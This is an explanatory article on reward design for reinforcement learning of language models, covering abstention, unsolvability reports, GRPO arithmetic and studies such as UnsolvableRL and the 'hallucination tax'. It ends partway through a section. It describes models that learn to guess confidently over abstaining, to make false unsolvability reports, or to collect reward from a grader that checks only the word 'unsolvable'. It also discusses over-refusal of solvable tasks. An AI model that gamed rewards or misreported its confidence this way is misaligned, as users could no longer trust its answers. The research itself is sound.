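# Reward design for reinforcement learning that combines accuracy, abstention on unsolvable tasks and difficulty

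## Why a reward for correct answers alone is not enough

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each response a number called its reward, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers use it after a model's initial training, often on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where a program can check the answer. Reward design is the choice of the scoring rule. The simplest rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It improves accuracy, but it also tends to produce models that answer everything, including questions that have no answer and questions they will probably get wrong. Designs that try to correct this add separate rewards for reporting that a task has no solution and for declining a task that is too hard.

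The arithmetic game Game24 shows the problem on a small scale. A player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The numbers 4, 4, 6 and 12 have a solution, (12 − 4 − 4) × 6 = 24. The numbers 1, 1, 1 and 7 have none, since the largest result they can give is (1 + 1 + 1) × 7 = 21 (own calculation). A correct-or-nothing reward scores the possible responses as follows.

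| Response | 4, 4, 6, 12 | 1, 1, 1, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| An expression that equals 24 | 1 | cannot occur |
| An expression that does not equal 24 | 0 | 0 |
| "This task has no solution" | 0 (and false) | 0 (but true) |
| "I do not expect to get this right" | 0 | 0 |

Saying that 1, 1, 1 and 7 have no solution is correct, but it earns the same reward as an invented expression. For 4, 4, 6 and 12, which can be solved, an attempt might earn a reward and a refusal never does, so guessing is always at least as good as refusing. Most training runs include no unsolvable tasks. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) observe in *Abstain-R1* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning assumes every question has an answer and includes no explicit reward for refusing.

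### Two questions about a task

A task can be solvable and still be beyond a particular model's ability. Arithmetic alone determines whether 1, 1, 1 and 7 can make 24, but whether a model can find (12 − 4 − 4) × 6 also depends on the model. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats solvability and difficulty as independent and builds a training method, UnsolvableRL, on that separation. The method aims to train a model to solve solvable tasks within its ability, report unsolvable tasks as unsolvable, and abstain on solvable tasks beyond its ability, meaning those it currently usually gets wrong.

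Peng and colleagues set no separate target for the fourth combination, an unsolvable task whose flaw the model cannot find. If the model reported such a task as unsolvable, it would be right only by luck, so abstaining seems more honest.

An unsolvability report and an abstention can look alike, but the report is a claim about the task, while the abstention is a claim about the model. Whether the report is true doesn't depend on which model makes it. For Game24, a program can check it. Peng and colleagues use one that tries every way of combining the numbers, in exact fractions, and labels a set unsolvable only when none of them gives 24. The truth of an abstention, however, can change during training. On solvable Hitori puzzles (a game of shading numbers in a grid), the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B scored 34.5% before UnsolvableRL and 63.5% after it. Many abstentions that would have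 been reasonable at the start would therefore have been over-refusals by the end, that is, refusals of tasks the model could have solved.

A reader who gets a correct report that a task is unsolvable should repair the task, while a reader who gets an abstention should try a stronger model or ask an expert. A false report of unsolvability is worse than either response because it may lead someone to give up on a task that has an answer.

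Much of the literature does not distinguish the two kinds of response. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) count any response that declines to answer definitively as an abstention, across six kinds of question: those with unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, subjective answers, missing context or unclear intent. Liang and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes questions whose meaning is unclear. Several of the experiments below accept a single "I don't know" for everything, so "refusal" here means either kind of response.

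### How a reward becomes an update

A verifiable reward comes from checking a response with a program or against a reference answer. For Game24, the program checks that the expression uses each number once and equals 24. For a competition problem, it compares the model's final answer with the known one. The alternative is a learned model of human preference, which predicts how much a person would like the response and can reward an answer for sounding right even if it is wrong.

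Most of the methods that pay for abstention turn these scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In each step the model writes a group of *G* responses to the same task, eight for example, and the program scores every one. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

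$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response *i*, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the *G* rewards. Peng and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The update then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it has a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero.

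The algorithm also limits how far one step can go. It multiplies each response's advantage by the ratio of the response's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it. Moving this ratio outside a narrow band around 1 doesn't improve the objective any further. Many versions also subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference copy of the model. Older algorithms train a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

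Suppose the model writes eight responses to 4, 4, 6 and 12, of which two are correct, five are wrong and one is an abstention. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. Each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the other six has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 (own calculation). The update therefore penalizes the abstention as much as each wrong expression.

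For 1, 1, 1 and 7, every response earns 0, so the mean and every advantage are 0 and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. The rewards also contribute nothing when all eight responses are correct, or when a solvable task is so hard that all eight fail. Abstention would be most useful in that last case, but it earns the same reward there as a confident error.

Penalising errors does not help if abstentions receive the same penalty. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a group containing one abstention and one false answer, with a reward of +1 for correct answers and −1 for everything else. Both responses earn −1, so neither has an advantage. Because the advantage formula subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, a +1/−1 reward yields the same advantages as a 1/0 reward in every group (own calculation). When a share *q* of the group is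 correct, each abstention has an advantage of $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, which is never above zero. It is −0.38 with one correct response in eight and −1.73 with six in eight (own calculation). The model should answer when six in eight responses are correct, but when only one is, the training still pushes it towards answers that are wrong seven times out of eight.

This does not yet explain why a model would stop refusing unsolvable tasks, since groups for those tasks produce no such pressure. The effect has to carry over from solvable ones. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer an account of how it can. They study a model that chooses between two verdicts, using a version of GRPO that skips the division by $\sigma$. If the model gives one verdict with probability *h*, and that verdict pays $\mu_B$ on average against $\mu_C$ for the other, then a group of *n* responses pushes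 towards it with an expected strength of

$$(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,(\mu_B - \mu_C).$$

If the first verdict is abstention, with a reward of 0, and the second is an attempt that succeeds with probability *p*, the push becomes $-(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,p$ (own calculation). The push is against abstention on every task that the model sometimes gets right, and zero on the rest. It also fades as *h* approaches zero, because few groups then contain an abstention. A designer who adds a reward for abstaining at that point will have very few abstentions to reinforce.

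Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to first order, training a model towards a verdict on one task also shifts the same choice on other tasks, in proportion to how closely the tasks' gradients align. The gradient here is the direction of change in the model's weights that most raises the odds of the verdict. Their experiments on code are consistent with this. The model had to call Python functions correct or buggy, and updates on the correct functions made it more likely to answer "correct" in general. Even in runs whose payoffs slightly favoured honesty, the share of buggy functions that it called buggy fell nearly to zero before recovering. In the one run that used only buggy functions, that share rose from the start. These are small models that state their verdict at the beginning of the answer, so the coupling between tasks may be different in a model that reasons at length first. Still,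 it is a plausible way for a model trained never to refuse solvable tasks to learn never to refuse any task.

### Evidence that refusals disappear

In the most direct test, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer, but on these problems that reply always earned a reward of 0. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method with a second network, rather than GRPO, which suggests that the effect does not depend on GRPO's particular arithmetic.

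Shi and colleagues then measured refusals on three sets of unanswerable questions: 600 mathematical word problems from UMWP, 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, and 246 problems from their own set, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). Refusal rates fell for all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after it. Shi and colleagues report that the largest reductions exceeded 80%.

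To help isolate the cause, they also replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable variants and left the reward rule unchanged. That rule already gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable problem, but this reward was never given in the standard run. The table shows the refusal rate after standard training, then after training with the 10% mixture.

| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
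|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.75 |

For three of the four models, the same reinforcement learning procedure restored refusals once some tasks rewarded refusing, so reinforcement learning itself is not what removes them. The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% of these tasks before its refusals rose much. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by a few points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 90% to 85% on grade-school word problems, and the largest loss was 10 points, on a set of only 40 questions.

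The size of these effects should be interpreted with caution. Before training, the models refused on average only 0 to 20% of the time, so training removed only a weak habit. The measure counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the place reserved for the final answer, so a response that explained the missing information in other words was scored as a failure. The unanswerable training problems came from another language model, o3-mini, and two of the researchers judged about 87% of the modifications in a sample to be correct.

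The near-perfect SelfAware scores deserve the most doubt. The answerable test sets were all mathematical, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well. The scores are therefore weak evidence for Shi and colleagues' view that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

Other comparisons support the same conclusion, though they isolate the cause less well. Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets and found that two reasoning models refused 24% less on average than the ordinary versions they came from. However, those two models learned by imitating written reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. Their analysis of Tülu 3 is more relevant. Its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training, and the stage with verifiable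 rewards made refusal worse. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that a two-valued reward cut abstention on factual questions to nearly zero.

The pattern persists in newer models. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and ordinary instruction-following versions of six models, among them Qwen3, Olmo-3.1, Falcon-H1 and Phi-4-mini. They used 500 test questions from each of two benchmarks and warned in the prompt that information might be missing. Overall, the ordinary versions were better at refusing unanswerable questions than at answering answerable ones, while the reasoning versions were better at answering than at refusing. The reasoning versions often mentioned the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. Tsvilodub and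 colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning training. That is likely, but released versions of a model differ in their data and training stages as well as their reward, so the comparison cannot isolate the reward's effect.

Peng and colleagues got mixed results when they trained three models on solvable tasks only, as a check on their own method. In Llama3-8B-Distill, accuracy on solvable tasks rose from 15.9% to 39.6% while the share of unsolvable tasks that it reported as unsolvable fell from 34.6% to 4.1%, which is broadly consistent with the other studies. In contrast to those studies, that share rose from 38.8% to 62.6% in Qwen3-4B, and it also rose in Qwen3-1.7B. On Game24 alone, the share fell from 48% to 2% in the Llama model and rose from 17% to 92% in Qwen3-4B.

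The check may not have rewarded accuracy alone. Peng and colleagues describe removing the unsolvable tasks and the penalty for false unsolvability reports, but they do not mention removing the reward for abstention. It is also possible that getting better at searching for solutions made the Qwen models better at noticing when there are none, and that this outweighed the pressure against refusing. Either way, a reward for correct answers does not favour the 92% over the 2%.

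## How payoffs decide whether a model answers, abstains or reports a task unsolvable

A reward that gives separate values to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions implies a confidence level above which answering has a higher average reward than abstaining. Comparing the two averages is enough to find that level. The simplest case is a model that can only answer or abstain, so this section starts there and covers unsolvable tasks afterwards.

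### Answering or abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns $R$, a wrong answer earns $W$ and an abstention earns $A$. If the model has a chance $c$ of being right, answering earns $cR + (1-c)W$ on average, while abstaining earns $A$ whatever happens. Answering is the better choice when

$$c > \frac{A - W}{R - W}.$$

The numerator is the reward the model loses by answering wrongly instead of abstaining, and the denominator is the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out in papers from 1957 and 1970 when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to classify an input. Engineers call this the reject option. The same rule applies to language models because it doesn't depend on what the answer is about.

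If a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, the threshold is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5, so the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 0.5. Under the correct-or-nothing reward, an abstention earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the threshold is 0 and the model should answer however small that chance is.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this last result for any test that marks responses only right or wrong. Some answer must score 1, so at least one answer has a positive chance of scoring, while abstaining always scores 0. Abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit.

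The proof applies only to tasks that have a correct answer, so it does not cover unsolvable ones. But a model should still guess if it assigns even a small probability to the task being solvable and its guess being right.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing the threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. If a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0, a penalty of $L$ for a wrong answer puts the threshold at $L/(1+L)$. To place it at a confidence target $t$, the designer sets

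$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The table applies this to a model with an 80% chance of being right (own calculation).

| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75. The formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026), corrects this and uses penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for targets of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

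The *Nature* version also shows that a penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining are two ways of writing the same incentive. For example, suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each value and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, the reward in the middle row of the table. This rescaling changes no decision, because it keeps every comparison between average rewards the same. GRPO's advantage formula also cancels it (own calculation). So although the reward has three values, a designer balancing only answering and abstaining chooses just one number, the threshold.

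The right confidence threshold for answering is not obvious. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the threshold equals the abstention reward, so this ranking allows any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 (own calculation). The "net score" in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which sets the threshold at 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than a threshold of 0 but not right everywhere, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator.

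The choice of payoffs can change which model ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets over three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors. If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong answer −1, o4-mini averages below −0.5 per question, worse than a model that never answers (own calculation).

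### Adding a report that the task is unsolvable

UnsolvableRL adds the option of reporting a task as unsolvable. Peng and colleagues give +1 for a correct answer to a solvable task and +1 for reporting an unsolvable task as unsolvable. A wrong answer earns 0 on either kind of task, because they did not want to punish genuine attempts at reasoning. Reporting a solvable task as unsolvable earns ρ, the false-unsolvable penalty, which they set at −0.5. Their abstention reward varies with the model's accuracy on the task, but a fixed value *a* is enough to show how the rewards for each response compare.

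| Response | Task is solvable | Task is unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 |
| Unsolvability report | ρ | 1 |
| Abstention | *a* | *a* |

The choice now depends on the probability *p* that the model assigns to the task being unsolvable and on its chance ε of solving the task if a solution exists. On average, answering earns $(1-p)\varepsilon$, reporting the task unsolvable earns $p + (1-p)\rho$, and abstaining earns *a*.

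Peng and colleagues leave abstention aside and compare answering with reporting. Answering is better when

$$(1-p)\,\varepsilon > p + (1-p)\,\rho.$$

Moving the penalty term to the left and dividing by $1-p$ gives a condition on the odds that the task is unsolvable:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} < \varepsilon - \rho.$$

Solving for *p* gives the form in which they state it:

$$p < \frac{\varepsilon - \rho}{1 + \varepsilon - \rho}.$$

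Since ρ is negative, the odds form means that the odds of unsolvability must be lower than the chance of solving the task plus the size of the penalty.

Peng and colleagues calculate the threshold for a weak model with ε = 0.1. Without a penalty it is 0.1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.09, so the model should answer only when it is more than 91% sure that a solution exists. With ρ = −0.5 the threshold rises to 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375, so the model needs to be only 62.5% sure.

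A report that a task is unsolvable can be right or wrong, so Chow's rule applies to it too. Such a report has a higher expected reward than a response that earns nothing when *p* exceeds 0.5 / 1.5, or one third (own calculation). This threshold is low, given the harm that a false report can do. Raising it to 50% would require ρ = −1, and raising it to 90% would require ρ = −9, by the same formula as the confidence targets. An abstention reward also raises the threshold, because the report's expected reward must then exceed *a* instead of 0. With *a* = 0.2, *p* must exceed 0.7 / 1.5 ≈ 0.47.

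The next table compares all three responses with *a* = 0.2 and ρ = −0.5 (own calculation).

| *p* | ε | Answer | Unsolvability report | Abstention | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.20 | Abstain |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Report unsolvable |

When *p* is 0.3, halving ε halves the value of answering but doesn't change the value of abstaining or of reporting the task unsolvable, so abstaining becomes the best response. When *p* rises to 0.6, reporting becomes the best response, even though the model would have a fair chance of answering correctly if the task were solvable.

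Without the penalty, reporting the task unsolvable would be the best response in every row. It would earn 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, more than answering or abstaining. The model would call tasks unsolvable even when it estimated a 70% chance that they had a solution. The penalty therefore preserves abstention as well as answering, which a comparison of only answering and reporting would not show.

Abstention also needs a reward above zero in UnsolvableRL. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the average reward for answering is never below zero, and an abstention reward of zero could at best equal it.

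### Testing the claim about universal rejection

Peng and colleagues argue that without a penalty the model would settle into reporting every task as unsolvable, and that a penalty of ρ = −0.5 prevents this. The penalty does move the threshold to 0.375, as they calculate, but this helps only if the model's belief is below that value. A model that cannot yet tell solvable from unsolvable tasks has little reason to hold such a belief.

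Suppose half the tasks are unsolvable and the model cannot tell which, so *p* = 0.5 for every task, and keep ε at 0.1. Reporting everything as unsolvable earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, while answering everything earns 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Even with the penalty, reporting everything as unsolvable earns five times as much. For answering to earn more, ε − ρ would have to exceed the odds of unsolvability, which are 1, so ρ would have to be below −0.9 (own calculation).

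The actual training mixture is slightly more favourable. UnsolvableQA, the dataset that Peng and colleagues built for the method, has 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable training tasks, so the odds of a task being unsolvable are 0.83. At ρ = −0.5, answering everything beats rejecting everything only if the model solves more than 33% of the solvable tasks. Judging roughly by accuracy on the test tasks before training, Qwen3-4B meets this condition, with 43.4%. Qwen3-1.7B (23.0%) and Llama3-8B-Distill (15.9%) do not, and would need a ρ below about −0.60 and −0.67 respectively (own calculation). So ρ = −0.5 might be low enough to make answering everything the better option for one of the three models, but it is not low enough in general.

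There is also direct evidence that something other than the penalty prevents collapse. Peng and colleagues trained both Qwen models on the full mixture without it. For Qwen3-4B, the same arithmetic gives 0.45 for rejecting everything and 0.24 for answering everything, so the model should have collapsed if it could not tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. After 120 training steps, it solved 60.6% of the solvable tasks and reported 84.8% of the unsolvable ones. Qwen3-1.7B solved 21.6% and reported 85.0%. A model that rejected everything would have solved none, so these results show no sign of the predicted collapse, although it might still have happened in a longer run.

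The most likely reason is that a reasoning model can look at the task before choosing. In Game24, a model that finds (12 − 4 − 4) × 6 can check that it equals 24. *p* is then practically zero, and answering earns 1. Suppose half the tasks are unsolvable, and a model searches for a solution, answers if it finds one and otherwise reports the task as unsolvable. If the search succeeds on 10% of the solvable tasks, the model earns an average of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 even without a penalty, against 0.5 for universal rejection. With ρ = −0.5, it earns 0.325 against 0.25 (own calculation). Universal rejection is never the best policy for a model that can check its own solutions, whatever the value of ρ. The argument is weaker for competition mathematics, where a model can mistake its own wrong answer for a correct one.

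But this policy is far from honest, because it reports 90% of the solvable tasks as unsolvable. After a failed search, the probability that the task is unsolvable is only 0.5 / 0.95 ≈ 0.53, yet reporting it as unsolvable still earns 0.29 on average, more than the 0.2 for abstaining. Abstaining would earn more only if ρ were below about −0.69 (own calculation). A penalty may therefore affect what the model does after a failed search more than whether it keeps searching.

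GRPO's comparison of responses within a group also offers some protection against false reports. On a solvable task, a false report never gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, and any correct answer in the group makes reports less likely. Only unsolvable tasks reinforce reports. If the model can detect any difference between the two kinds of task, it can learn a different response for each. If it cannot, the opposing pressures from solvable and unsolvable tasks act on the same choice. Averaging Bottman and Oblomkov's formula over both kinds of task then gives exactly the inequality that Peng and colleagues derived (own calculation). The protection therefore depends on the model's ability to tell the tasks apart, which the group comparison helps it learn.

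The penalty for false reports still provides a learning signal when the whole group fails. Suppose the model gives six wrong answers and six false reports on a solvable task. Without the penalty, all twelve earn 0 and provide no signal. With it, the false reports earn less than the wrong answers, so the update discourages them.

Designers can also change the share of unsolvable tasks. For a model with ε = 0.1 that cannot tell solvable from unsolvable tasks, answering everything earns more reward than refusing everything if ρ is −0.5 and fewer than 37.5% of the tasks are unsolvable. With no penalty for false refusals, the share must be below 9%. This may be part of why Shi and colleagues could use a mixture with 10% unsolvable tasks without such a penalty. With that mixture, answering everything earns more for any model that solves more than about 11% of the solvable problems (own calculation).

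A larger penalty makes reporting a task unsolvable riskier for an unsure model, even when the report would be correct. In short tests by Peng and colleagues, penalties of −1 and −2 reduced correct reports by more than they increased solved tasks.

### What the calculation assumes

These thresholds assume that the model knows *p* and ε. A model that overestimates its ability can make the wrong choice under the same payoffs. In the table's second row, a model that believes ε is 0.4 when it is really 0.2 will answer because it expects to earn 0.28. It will earn 0.14 on average, while abstaining would earn 0.20 (own calculation).

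Kalai and colleagues' experiment for the *Nature* version suggests that such errors are common. They gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and stated in the prompt how much credit an abstention would earn, which they call an open rubric. The models abstained more often when the credit was higher. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the scoring. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, and each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

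A second version of the test gave each model better information about its own reliability. The model wrote two responses, judged whether they agreed, and abstained if they did not. With the scoring stated and a penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30, so knowing the payoffs had not been enough for it to get the best score it could. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, with no rubric in the prompt, the same procedure lowered its score from 0.49 to 0.42. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it does not show what a model could learn from training on these payoffs.

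Reinforcement learning may itself make a model worse at judging how likely its answers are to be correct, which it needs to do to decide when to abstain. The 2025 preprint reproduces OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy after initial training, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

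The UnsolvableRL prompt gives no payoffs or other numbers, so the model has to learn the thresholds from the rewards. The prompt asks for an unsolvability report if the model believes the task is unsolvable, and for an abstention if the model's reasoning is still confused after a long attempt and its answer is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the threshold, because without one a cautious model and a bold model can each be best under some penalty, and no model that makes mistakes can be best under all of them. They acknowledge in the *Nature* version that users rarely state a threshold, which is a reason to test models without one too.

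The other assumption is that training maximises the average raw reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for a task's responses, so the task's influence also depends on how much their rewards vary. Rare responses are also a problem. A model that writes one unsolvability report in ten thousand responses will almost never have one to reinforce in a group of twelve, the size Peng and colleagues use, so it may go on answering for a long time even if the reward favours reporting.

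## Rewarding a correct report that a task is unsolvable

To reward a correct report that a task is unsolvable, a designer has to know beforehand that the task has no solution. A program can check a proposed Game24 expression in a few operations, but to confirm that four numbers have no solution, it must rule out every possible expression. No program can do this for competition mathematics in general, so the designer has to rely on labels from people or a language model, and errors in those labels lead to errors in the reward.

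### Where the labels come from

Peng and colleagues built UnsolvableQA from five kinds of logic puzzle and from problems in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The paper's first version lists 637 training and 699 test problems. The training problems divide as follows.

| Task | Solvable | Unsolvable | Source of the "unsolvable" label |
|---|---|---|---|
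| Game24 | 50 | 50 | Search through every expression |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 48 | 48 | Logic solver |
| Hamiltonian path | 50 | 50 | Logic solver |
| Hitori | 50 | 50 | Constraint solver |
| Maze | 100 | 59 | Search of every reachable cell |
| AIME mathematics | 50 | 32 | Language model |

Four numbers give at most 7,680 Game24 expressions (24 orderings × 5 bracket placements × 64 choices of operations; own calculation). The search uses exact fractions because rounding can produce false labels. For example, 3, 3, 8 and 8 have the solution 8 / (3 − 8/3) = 24, but ordinary computer arithmetic gives 23.99999999999999 (own example).

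A Hamiltonian path is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, and a Hamiltonian cycle also returns to its start. The program turns the puzzle into true-or-false statements of the form "point *v* is stop number *i*". It requires every point to have one place in the route, every place to have one point, and consecutive stops to share a link. The MiniSat solver then looks for a way to satisfy all these requirements. If it proves there is none, the network has no such route.

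In Hitori, the unshaded cells may not repeat a number within a row or column, shaded cells may not share a side, and the unshaded cells must stay connected. A constraint solver finds every shading that meets the first two rules, and a second check discards those that leave the unshaded cells disconnected. Puzzles with no remaining solution become unsolvable tasks, and puzzles with exactly one become solvable tasks. For mazes, the program marks every cell reachable from the start, and the maze is unsolvable if the exit is unmarked.

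Each of these labels is provably correct unless the code has a bug, but the puzzles can still contain shortcuts. Peng and colleagues make an unsolvable maze by blocking a cell on a route through a solvable one, so the two look similar. But their unsolvable networks contain a disconnected part, a bottleneck or too many dead ends. Finding such a defect is a valid way to show that no route exists, but a model trained on these networks may learn to look only for these defects and miss less obvious ones.

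For mathematics, Peng and colleagues use a method they call Reverse Construction. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, first solves an existing problem and writes out its reasoning. It then introduces a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step so that it violates a mathematical axiom. Next it writes a new problem to match the altered solution.

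The same model then checks the result. It first looks for the contradiction without the plan. If it doesn't find it, it receives the plan and judges whether the problem is unsolvable. Peng and colleagues keep only the problems that pass.

A small example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a problem asks for x² + y², given that x + y = 10 and xy = 21. The two numbers are 3 and 7, so the answer is 58. Adding the condition x − y = 5 makes the problem unsolvable, because 3 and 7 differ by 4. But if the worked solution sets x = 7 and y = 3, the model might instead add y − x = 4. This contradicts the worked solution but not the problem, since x = 3 and y = 7 meet every condition and still give 58 (own example).

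DeepSeek-Reasoner would probably catch an error this simple, but it might miss one in a competition problem because it would be checking its own work. Showing it the plan also weakens the second check, since the plan already contains the conclusion the model is supposed to test.

With a wrong label of this kind, a correct answer earns 0 and a false report that the problem is unsolvable earns +1. In a group of twelve responses with six of each, the correct answers have an advantage of −1 and the false reports +1 (own calculation). Wrong labels can also reward a model for recognising edited problems instead of finding contradictions. In the sample that Song, Shi and Zhao checked from their SUM dataset, about 13% of the edits were faulty. If all the faulty edits left the problems solvable, a model that reported every edited problem as unsolvable would earn 1 on average, while a model that reported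 only the unsolvable ones would earn 0.87 (own calculation).

The effect on UnsolvableRL's training is probably small. Only 32 of the 289 unsolvable training tasks are in mathematics, so the same error rate would give about four wrong labels (own calculation).

The models were also slower to learn to report mathematical contradictions. In the paper's first version, Qwen3-4B's rate of correct reports rose from 17.0% to 98.5% on Game24 in 120 steps, but only from 25.3% to 52.7% on AIME problems. By step 320 the AIME figure was probably about 62%. The paper's table gives 85.0%, but this does not fit the six-domain average in the same table (own calculation). Wrong labels may have slowed the learning, but so may the small number of examples and the difficulty of finding a contradiction in a competition problem.

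### The accuracy and detection terms

UnsolvableRL scores answers with an accuracy term and unsolvability reports with a detection term, using the payoffs given earlier. It scores abstentions with a separate term that depends on difficulty.

| Response | Reward | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a solvable task | +1 | Accuracy |
| Wrong answer to a solvable task | 0 | Accuracy |
| Report that a solvable task is unsolvable | −0.5 | Detection |
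| Report that an unsolvable task is unsolvable | +1 | Detection |
| Any answer to an unsolvable task | 0 | Detection |

The program scores a report by looking for the word "unsolvable" in the final answer field and comparing it with the task's label. It does not check the reasoning, so a model that correctly answers "unsolvable" but cites a nonexistent contradiction still earns +1.

GRPO strongly reinforces correct reports when they are rare. If one response in twelve correctly reports that a task is unsolvable and the other eleven invent answers, the report has an advantage of 3.32 and each invented answer has an advantage of −0.30 (own calculation). A model that occasionally reports unsolvable tasks can therefore quickly learn to report them more often.

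Leaving abstentions aside, the size of the false-unsolvable penalty matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and false reports together. If a group has eleven wrong answers and one false report on a solvable task, the report's advantage is −3.32 whether the penalty is −0.5, −1 or −2, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. The next table shows the advantages in a group with six correct answers, four wrong answers and two false reports (own calculation).

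| Penalty ρ | Correct answer | Wrong answer | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.5 | 0.96 | −0.69 | −1.51 |
| −1 | 0.89 | −0.45 | −1.79 |
| −2 | 0.78 | −0.16 | −2.03 |

A larger penalty discourages false reports more strongly but discourages wrong answers less, and with a penalty of −2 a wrong answer is almost neutral.

Peng and colleagues compared only penalties of −0.5, −1 and −2, averaging two 40-step runs for each. Their choice, −0.5, performed best. They did not test 0 or a mild penalty such as −0.1, so the sweep cannot show that a penalty is better than none.

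### What the penalty and the unsolvable tasks contribute

In a separate experiment, Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B for 120 steps in each of four ways, with or without unsolvable tasks and with or without the penalty.

When the training mixture included unsolvable tasks, adding the penalty raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on solvable tasks from 60.6% to 62.6% and lowered its correct reports from 84.8% to 81.5%. The mean of the two scores fell from 72.7 to 72.0 for Qwen3-4B and from 53.3 to 49.2 for Qwen3-1.7B.

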